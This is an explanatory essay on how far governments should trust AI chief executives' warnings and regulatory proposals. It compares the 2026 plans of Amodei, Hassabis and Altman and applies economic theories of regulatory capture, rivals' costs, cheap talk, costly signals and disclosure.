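# Should AI Chief Executives' Statements Shape Government AI Policy?

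## What do AI chief executives tell governments, and what is the dispute about?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Three of them figure most in policy debates: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Demis Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind in July 2026, when he published his plan for regulating the industry. They testify before legislatures and write essays on what the law should be. In June 2026 they also met heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where Altman sat next to President Trump and spoke before any other executive, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

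Governments have a reason to listen to AI chief executives because their companies know things officials don't. Economists call this an information asymmetry, where a regulated company knows much more about its product than the regulator does, and in AI the gap is wide. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but developers train frontier models inside data centres with little outside visibility.

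Governments also have a reason for caution, because the companies gain or lose by what governments decide. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns the regulation that covers it away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen without bribery, for example when a company persuades officials to adopt a test that its models already pass, or compliance requirements that it can afford to meet but a start-up can't.

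Preemption, a term that comes up constantly in the American debate, means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier AI safety, so a company that asks Congress for a federal framework with preemption is asking it both to create new rules and to override some existing ones.

### Four kinds of statement

What executives tell governments falls into four kinds, and a listener has to check each of them differently.

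- A forecast is a claim about what AI will be able to do and by when. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wrote that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is "probably only a few short years away". Time settles a forecast, though often after the decision that depended on it.
- A warning is a claim that AI could do harm. On 10 June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that after the cybersecurity risks already visible, "biological risks may soon follow". Warnings are harder to score than forecasts. If no biological attack comes, Amodei may have been wrong, or the precautions may have worked.
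- A report is an account of the company's own models or incidents. In the same essay Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". An outsider with access to the model and the company's records can check a report straight away.
- A proposal is a suggested rule. On 16 May 2023 Altman told US senators that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, reported. A proposal can't be true or false. What matters is what it would do, and to whom.

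Executives rarely keep the four separate. Amodei's essay uses all of them to build one argument. He starts with a forecast that if AI keeps improving with added computing power for another year or two, it will likely become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then reports on Mythos to show that the danger has already arrived, warns of similar danger in biology and from AI systems acting outside human control, and offers his proposal as the remedy. A reader can accept one part of this argument without accepting the rest, for example by believing everything Amodei writes about Mythos but doubting the forecast, or by believing the forecast but wanting quite different rules.

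### How the positions moved

Altman made his licensing proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, where Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, also testified (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He was answering Senator John Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses what they would do. The agency Altman proposed could also revoke licences. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he also wanted models to pass tests before release, and he told the senators that the United States should go first but that "to be effective we do need something global".

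Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified again, before the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing on winning the AI race against China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. A senator asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

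This is not strictly a reversal, because the question included the term "heavy-handed", and a person can favour a narrow licence for a few very powerful systems while opposing a broad European one. Still, Altman had asked for a licence and a test before release, which together are a kind of prior approval. Another exchange that day also suggests a shift. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to help develop AI standards. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave said yes, as did the president of Microsoft. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) called the session a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders,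 including Altman.

AI systems had become more capable between the two hearings, so if Altman had been worried only about capability, he would have moved towards licensing, not away from it. But the politics had shifted against licensing. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of the room.

Amodei also changed his position in steps, and he explained why. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, because he thought that rules written before the risks were clear would miss the important ones. He cited Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, under which the company had repeatedly put effort into fixed requirements that turned out to matter little. In 2025 Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and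 report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei said that the risks were "clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough.

By then Washington had started to act without a settled procedure. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States now had the power and the will to stop a frontier model, but no clear answer on who should make that decision or on what evidence. The executives' proposals that summer offered answers to those questions.

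### The three proposals of summer 2026

Each executive pointed to an existing regulator as a model. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates Wall Street under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Altman, in a *Financial Times* article of 1 July, cited aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The full article, Altman (2026), is available in Arabic translation as *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, and SiliconANGLE quotes parts of the English.

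| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets or applies the standards | A federal agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects | A standards body under federal oversight, with most of its money from industry | A US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others |
| Which systems | Models above a threshold of computing power | Models above benchmark scores that the body sets and updates | Advanced models, with no threshold given |
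| When it binds | From the start | Voluntary at first; later a condition of entry to the US market | When a country joins and accepts the rules |
| Main sanction | The government blocks or reverses a release | A model that fails can't launch in the US, once the test is compulsory | Countries and companies outside the rules go without assured access to advanced systems |

Amodei's plan gives the state the most power, but it also limits that power. Testers would look at only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds and in light of an outside assessment, with safeguards against political favouritism. News reports usually describe the plan as a call for a new federal agency, but Amodei's own text also allows for private organisations to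 do the testing. In either version, the government decides whether to block a model.

Hassabis wanted to begin with less compulsion and add more over time. Developers would hand over models up to 30 days before release. The body would at first consult developers when writing its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Start-ups and universities whose models fell below the threshold would be exempt. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to see it running before the end of 2026. A contributor to Lawfare had already proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had adopted the idea in June. Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg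 reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Fortune (2026).

Countries would join Altman's forum by following its rules, and companies there would go through regular audits and certification. In return, they would get dependable access to advanced systems. He wrote that the forum could also act as a check on developers and on "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", but he did not say how anyone would enforce this on a developer that raced anyway.

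OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) is the better guide to the company's position on what should happen inside the United States. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI testing office, be required to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI also asked Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks, which neither Amodei nor Hassabis does in his essay.

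Amodei wants a body that can limit access to systems judged too dangerous from the first day, and Hassabis wants one that can do so after a trial period. OpenAI's domestic plan leaves the final decision to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), comparing the OpenAI and Anthropic documents, called Anthropic's a "sharply different answer" on this point. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* nonetheless presented the three men as agreed on bodies with the power to limit access.

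The three agree on other points. They all want someone outside the company to examine frontier models, name cyberattacks and biological weapons among the dangers, and want the United States to lead. Their proposals target the few most powerful models and would leave most of the industry alone.

### What the dispute is about

Altman told the leaders in Evian, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Few people would dispute that principle, but it's much harder to apply, because officials who want to decide for themselves still need facts, many of which are held by the laboratories. OpenAI wrote that policymakers have limited visibility into how far AI is already speeding up AI development, which it thinks may become the defining safety problem of the coming decade.

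Critics of the executives' influence have different objections. Some fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety could end up protecting the companies that proposed them. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and developers who publish their models openly would find it much harder. David Sacks, an investor who has served as Trump's adviser on AI, objects to the rules themselves. He called a proposed AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and argued that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such constraint, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump took a harder line in September 2026, dismissing efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" when Amodei, Altman and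 Elon Musk of xAI called for more oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

A third group would accept the executives' standards plan but change its terms. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept the plan only if government and civil society help write the standards and those standards are enforceable.

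A closer reading of the proposals doesn't settle who is right, because the contested clauses have two plausible explanations. Hassabis would let developers help write the first tests. They know best what to test for, but they would also be shaping the tests for their own models. OpenAI's deadline rule would stop an understaffed office from holding up useful products for months. It would also let developers release models that the government hasn't finished checking whenever Congress underfunds the office. An official can identify both effects from the text but not how likely each one is, and the people best placed to estimate that work for the companies.

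## Why would an executive warn about their own product or ask to be regulated?

Chief executives sometimes ask for regulation, even though companies usually resist rules that cost them money. The simplest explanation is that the executives believe what they say. They may also want a rule because it would bind their competitors too, or hurt those competitors more than their own company. They may be backing a mild rule to prevent a strict one. A warning can also work as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful, and it can protect the company from blame if something goes wrong later.

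Several of these explanations can be true of one person at once, and they mostly predict the same speeches. They make different predictions about the details of the rule and about how the company behaves when the politics change.

### Why industries ask for regulation

George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* offers one explanation for why companies ask to be regulated. Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people and companies can't, so an industry can use the state's power to collect subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fix prices. Stigler expected a strong industry to prefer barriers to new competitors over subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share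 of the money. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the idea on weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the railways, which were losing freight to them, helped shape some of the limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers had many trucks, where rail journeys were long enough for trucks to pose little threat to the railways, and where the roads were good. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. Heavy trucks damage weak roads, so the limits served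 the public as well as the railways.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave this mixture of motives its name. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle reviewed costly regulations and was surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. His paper explains this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, has applied the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory doesn't fit exactly, because Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are different people, whereas an AI chief executive can make the moral argument and also run the company that profits.

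Stigler overstated his claim. An article in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of his paper. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's softer version, that rules which improve health or safety on balance can still reduce competition. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market. Neither example shows that the rule was a mistake or that the large firms wrote it.

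Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold most of the power. In surveys, between 62% and 79% of people support AI regulation, but by this argument their support offers little protection against capture, because the design of the regulatory process matters as much as its goals.

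One reply is that showing companies have actually captured AI rules takes a different kind of evidence from showing that they could. Another is that leaving an industry unregulated also favours someone. Yandle observed that regulation relieves some and burdens others, so removing it does too. Regulation doesn't always favour the largest firms, either. When the United States gave out oil import quotas in 1959, Stigler reported, the smallest refiners got quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Metcalf's argument therefore justifies asking whom each clause of an AI bill would help, but it is a weak reason to have no bill.

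### How a safety rule can hurt a rival

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can do better by raising its rivals' costs than by selling below cost to drive them out. Selling below cost loses money while it lasts. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals survive, because firms with higher costs produce less, which lets the dominant firm raise its price or sell more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

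The strategy pays when it raises the price that the dominant firm can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Salop and Scheffman give the condition in a form that comes to this:

rise in own average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, while ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and rivals' supply respond to price. Suppose the firm has 60% of the market and ε and εₛ both equal 1. The square bracket then comes to 3.5. If a rule adds $7 to rivals' cost of producing one more unit, the dominant firm can charge $2 more, so it gains from any such rule that adds less than $2 to its own average cost. An executive's statement that a proposed rule would also cost their own company money therefore proves little. If a market is hard to enter and customers can't easily do without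 the product, even a rule that raises everyone's costs equally can raise the whole industry's profits.

Many safety costs, however, are fixed. A company needs a security team, auditors and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If complying with a frontier AI law cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a firm earning $20 billion and 40% for a firm earning $50 million. A fixed cost doesn't change what it costs to serve one more customer, so it gives the firms that stay in the market no direct reason to raise prices. It helps the large firm by driving small ones out or deterring new ones from starting. Earlier work had concentrated on costs that vary with output, but Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* extended the theory to fixed costs.

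The 2026 proposals would be easier on small firms than the example suggests. Amodei and Hassabis would both cover only models above a threshold, so the firm earning $50 million would pay only if its investors had given it enough money to train a very large model. The burden would fall mainly on well-funded challengers. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the frontier moves so fast that a threshold set today will soon cover far more models, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A large company that wanted to burden its rivals would be happy for the threshold to stay the same.

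### Why a sincere company might race and still ask for a law

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or go slowly, which leaves time for testing. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by going slowly and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. Promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking the promise.

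If a law took 2 away from any company that races, racing would bring 2 against a slow rival, less than the 3 from going slowly, and −1 against a racing rival, less than the 0 from going slowly. Each company would then do best by going slowly whatever the other did, and both would get 3. A company in this position can race today and sincerely ask for a law that would stop it from racing.

But the law works only if the expected penalty is greater than 1. If the penalty is 2 and the regulator catches only 40% of racing, the expected penalty is 0.8 and both companies race again. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar criticism of Amodei's September plan to slow AI development. Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf answered that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

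The law must also bind both companies. If only A faces the penalty, A goes slowly, B races, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the law. A company would therefore oppose a law that applied to it alone, whether or not it was sincere.

Amodei (2026) describes his own situation similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that commercial incentives can produce "a race to the bottom", but that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) also finds that competition makes AI developers underinvest in safety. He adds that they underinvest because they are unlikely to bear the harm their systems do to society. The table leaves out this second cause because it includes only the companies' payoffs. A pace that earns them 3 each could still be too dangerous for everyone else, so the law that companies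 want to escape the race may be weaker than the one the public needs.

The game explains why a company won't slow down alone, since it would lose the race, but it doesn't explain or excuse skipping steps that would barely set the company back, such as publishing its test results or reporting its accidents. If a step lowers a company's payoff by only 0.1 whatever the rival does, a company that takes the danger seriously has no reason to wait for a law. Amodei seems to accept this, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards the legislation he proposes.

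Karpf asks for more than steps that require little sacrifice. He notes that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A defender could reply that share sales pay for computing power, so Anthropic would lose the race if it alone delayed one. That may be right, but a company could say the same about almost any restraint. The reply is only convincing if the company can show how much the particular step would have set it back.

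### Mild rules, advertising and blame

A company that expects regulation may try to choose which kind it gets. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work can serve this purpose. They compare it to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to contain a larger fire.

Yew and Judge's main example is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Developers' safety policies promise certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, so they depend on evaluations. The companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to support such promises, but they also describe the science of evaluation as young and conclude that governments should help it mature before writing detailed laws. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, and Amodei made it in 2024 about California's SB 1047, writing that the youth of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,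 too early". Governments and universities then research evaluations, often with industry money. Yew and Judge argue that this research makes evaluations look more authoritative, which strengthens the case for leaving companies to their voluntary policies.

Yew and Judge are describing an effect that safety work can have. They do not argue that the tools fail to protect anyone or that the companies' stated reasons are necessarily false. The argument about a young science could also have been correct, because a law could have imposed on everyone the kind of fixed requirements that had proved of little use in Anthropic's own safety policy. An argument can be both convenient and true, so a better test than convenience is whether the company drops it when the evidence changes. By June 2026 Amodei had dropped it and asked for compulsory tests and a government power to block releases, which a company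 that only wanted to keep rules voluntary would not have done.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) distrusts large technology companies for the opposite reason. He fears that they will shape new AI laws to protect themselves, and would rather leave most problems to the general law on fraud, contracts and injury. Between them, these critics can see capture both when a company resists binding rules and when it asks for them. Each may be right about a particular case, but if a critic uses both arguments, no position the company takes could count in its favour.

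One explanation is that executives' warnings advertise their products. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "It is called 'existential risk.'" The charge has some merit, because the same forecast of AI's power could lead a regulator to restrict the technology and an investor to put money into it. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products in the weeks when Amodei was telling the public that AI was advancing too fast.

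But one of Trent's examples counts against him. He reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic days earlier, saying that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Someone who is leaving has much less reason to advertise the company's products. Coxon's statement is evidence that staff hold the belief in private, though it doesn't show that the belief is correct. Amodei also writes that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. So he didn't invent the concern to sell Anthropic's products, although he could still have shaped his later proposals to suit the company.

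Regulation can give a company legal protection from blame. Under Ball's proposal, a developer could voluntarily have its safety practices certified by a private body authorised by the government. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law. Ball, who wrote as a think-tank researcher and not for a developer, argues that this exchange would give companies a reason to accept a higher standard of care. The exchange would also give a company that expects lawsuits a reason to ask for oversight, whether or not it thought its models were dangerous.

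A warning that carries no legal protection is a poor defence in court, because a company that has publicly predicted a type of harm will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. A desire to avoid blame therefore explains a request for certification with legal protection much better than it explains a warning alone.

### Reasons to play the danger down

Commercial interest also leads some companies to oppose regulation. Nvidia designs most of the chips on which developers train frontier models, so it sells more when governments don't restrict training or exports. In January 2025 it called a Biden administration rule on chip exports "misguided". That June its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI.

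Meta's interest came from the way it released its Llama models. It let others download them and run them on their own computers, and called this open source, although critics disputed the label. Ball points out that a developer that releases a model this way usually can't monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. A law that holds the developer responsible for those things is much harder for such a company to obey than for one that keeps its models on its own servers. According to Yew and Judge, when California was considering SB 1047, the AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked the state to write open-source exceptions "throughout the bill". The Alliance said its reason was that responsible developers should be able to publish models with adequate safeguards. Meta's public argument was about innovation, and its example was the free operating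 system Linux.

Huang and Meta may well have believed their arguments, and open models do benefit researchers and small firms. But anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic could gain from regulation has to discount Nvidia's reassurances for the same reason. Frontier developers also have motives to reassure the public, because fear may lead customers to buy less and legislators to write the strict law that the company hoped to avoid.

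### Telling the explanations apart

Since a speech fits almost any of these motives, the useful evidence is in what the company does around it.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The executive gave the same warning before having a stake, or supports a rule that hurts their own company more than its rivals |
| Binding competitors too | The company accepts strict inspection and penalties for itself, but withdraws its support if a major rival escapes the rule |
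| Raising rivals' costs | The company insists on requirements it already meets, and opposes exemptions or cheaper compliance for smaller firms |
| Forestalling a strict rule | Support for regulation grows when a strict law is close, and fades when that threat goes away |
| Advertising | Warnings cluster around product launches and share sales, and dwell on impressive dangers while leaving out embarrassing faults |
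| Protection from blame | Support for the rule depends on a shield against lawsuits |
| Playing danger down for profit | Reassurances follow the company's sales: they change when its products or markets change, without new evidence on safety |

Altman's record fits forestalling fairly well. His support for licensing faded as Congress lost interest in it, and OpenAI's 2026 plan would replace state laws with a federal test that couldn't block a release. He may have honestly changed his mind, but someone who had would normally explain why.

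Amodei moved towards stricter rules and explained why, which is harder, though not impossible, to reconcile with forestalling. In the month he published his plan, Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although it had no settled procedure for such decisions. A law that limits the grounds for blocking a model would be milder for Anthropic than that, even though it is much stricter than the disclosure laws the company had backed before.

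An executive's motive doesn't determine whether a rule is good, just as bootleggers' support for closing bars on Sundays doesn't make the closures good or bad policy. But knowing the motive helps officials decide which clauses to check, because self-interest is most likely to show in the threshold, the exemptions, the choice of who writes the tests and any protection from lawsuits. Legislators can also change one of those clauses, for example by removing the protection from lawsuits or making compliance cheaper for small firms, and see whether the company still supports the bill.

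## How much can a listener learn from a speaker with a stake?

An official who can't tell why an executive issued a warning can still work out how much to believe it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, requires three numbers: how likely the official thought the danger was beforehand, how often this executive would warn if the danger were serious, and how often if it were not.

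In this invented example, an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular danger from AI is serious. The executive would warn about it 90% of the time if it is serious and 60% of the time if it isn't, because a warning can also attract investors or help to shape a law. In 1,000 such cases, the executive would warn about 180 of the 200 serious dangers and 480 of the 800 that aren't serious. Only 180 of the 660 warnings would be about serious dangers, so a warning should raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

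The company might do something expensive, such as shelving a finished product. If it would do this 50% of the time when the danger is serious and 5% of the time when it isn't, that gives 100 of the 200 cases where the danger is serious and 40 of the 800 where it isn't. The official's belief that the danger is serious should therefore rise to about 71%.

| What the official observes | How often, if the danger is serious | How often, if it isn't | Belief afterwards |
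|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| No warning | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| An expensive act | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| No expensive act | 50% | 95% | 12% |

The executive in this example warns about nearly every serious danger, but the official still learns little from a warning, because the amount learned depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 1.5 for the warning and 10 for the act. The official learns more when this executive doesn't warn, since someone who warns so readily would probably have warned if there were a serious danger.

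Most disagreements about how far to trust executives are about the 60% figure. Every commercial motive for issuing warnings raises that figure, and if it reached 90%, the warning would carry no information.

### What survives when talk is cheap

The calculation treats the executive's habits as fixed, but executives choose their words knowing that officials will discount them. Economists study this with models of cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model.

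When the model is applied to AI, a danger has a severity *m*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The executive knows *m*, but the official doesn't. The executive sends a message, and the official then sets the strictness of regulation, *y*. The official's loss is (*y* − *m*)², so the official wants strictness to match the severity. The executive's loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)², so the executive always wants rules stricter by *b* than the official does. For an executive who wants weaker rules than the official does, the directions of the results below are reversed.

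Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in a later paper also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, show why full honesty can't last in this situation. If the official believed every report, an executive who saw a danger of *m* would report *m* + *b* and get exactly the rules they wanted. The official can foresee this, so they won't take the figure at face value. The two can still communicate through a few vague messages, such as "low", "medium" and "high", each covering a range of severities.

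The bands have to be set so that the executive has no reason to lie about which one the danger is in. An official who hears a band responds with its midpoint. At the border between two bands, the executive must therefore like both midpoints equally. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at MIT, derives the condition for the cut-offs *a*:

*a*ₙ₊₁ = 2*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each band is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With two bands, the upper one is 4*b* wider than the lower, and both must fit between 0 and 1, so 4*b* must be less than 1. Once *b* reaches 1/4, there is no room for a second band, so every message means the same thing and the official learns nothing from it.

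At *b* = 1/20, each band is 0.2 wider than the last. Three bands fit because the second and third are 0.2 and 0.4 wider than the first, for a total extra width of 0.6. A fourth would raise that total to 1.2, which exceeds the scale's length of 1. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three bands puts the cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47.

| Message | Severity of the danger | Official's response |
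|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

So even when the executive wants rules only slightly stricter than the official does, the strongest warning covers more than half the scale. An executive who has seen something catastrophic can't give a warning that an executive who has seen something moderately bad wouldn't also give. "Low" is much more precise, because an executive who wants strict rules rarely has a reason to say it.

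Though vague, these three messages cut the official's average loss to about a fifth of what it would be with no message. The executive also does better, so both have a reason to keep talking.

The quantity *b* measures how far the executive and the official disagree about what to do, not the executive's wealth or character. A billionaire who wants the same rules as the official has a *b* of zero and no reason to mislead, while an academic who seems honest but wants much stricter rules may not be credible. At the extreme, some speakers want the same thing whatever the facts are. If a chipmaker would ask for looser export rules however dangerous the exports were, the official learns nothing about the danger from its request.

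Even a speaker like that can be informative on questions where they have no stake in the answer. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it is, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better. That statement raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. Similarly, an executive who always wants officials to worry more about AI could still be credible on whether cyberattacks or biological weapons are the more urgent worry, unless the company has a product to sell against one of them.

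People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found that speakers conveyed less as their interests moved away from the listener's, but consistently revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts.

### Making a statement expensive

Michael Spence shared a Nobel Prize in 2001 partly for explaining how people prove things about themselves that others can't see. In his best-known example, which Econlib's *Michael Spence* summarises, productive workers get degrees to show employers that they are productive. The degree works as a signal if studying is so much harder for unproductive workers that they don't find a degree worth getting. Economists call this a costly signal.

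A costly action is evidence of a company's sincerity only if it would cost an insincere company more overall. Suppose that holding back a finished model for three months costs a company $300 million in sales. A company that believes the model is dangerous expects the delay to save it $400 million in accidents and lawsuits, so it expects to gain $100 million overall. A company that believes the model is safe expects to save only $20 million, so it expects to lose $280 million. An official who sees the delay can infer that the company is worried, unless looking responsible is worth more than $280 million to it, as it might be just before a large sale of shares.

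A $50 million advertising campaign about the dangers of AI would be a much worse signal. The official would learn only that the company badly wants something, because the campaign costs the same whether or not the company believes the advertisements.

Warranties work the same way as the delay. Promising to repair a product costs a manufacturer little if the product rarely breaks. Likewise, a developer that is confident in its model could accept legal responsibility for the harm the model causes. An executive who says that a model is safe while asking for protection from lawsuits is declining to offer that warranty. The executive may have an innocent reason, since courts might hold the developer responsible for what its customers did, but the official should ask what the reason is.

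### Evidence that can be checked

Officials can check many of the reports that executives make about their own models, so the cheap-talk assumption that nothing can be checked doesn't hold for those reports. When a company can hide a fact but can't lie about it, its silence is informative.

Suppose an outside laboratory has scored the models of five companies for safety, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each company may keep its score secret but can't publish a false one. If all of them keep quiet, officials will assume that each model is average, at 50, so the companies with 75 and 100 publish. The average of the remaining three is now 25, so the company with 50 publishes. That leaves an average of 12.5, so the company with 25 publishes too. Only the company with 0 stays silent, and everyone can infer that it scored worst. Economists call this result unravelling. Grossman (1981) established it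 in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, as did Paul Milgrom in separate work the same year.

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that unravelling requires disclosure to cost nothing and the law against fraud to be strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Officials must also know that the company has the information. A developer that never tested its model for biological risks can truthfully say that it has no results, which gives it a reason not to test. Publishing detailed results on biological weapons might also help somebody build one, so a careful developer and one with something to hide could both stay silent and give that as the reason.

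The listener also has to be suspicious enough of silence. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. The people on the other side didn't treat silence as a bad enough sign. Businesses seem to know this. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association opposed a rule requiring every restaurant in Los Angeles County to display its hygiene grade. If silence always exposed bad firms, good firms would have little reason to resist compulsory disclosure.

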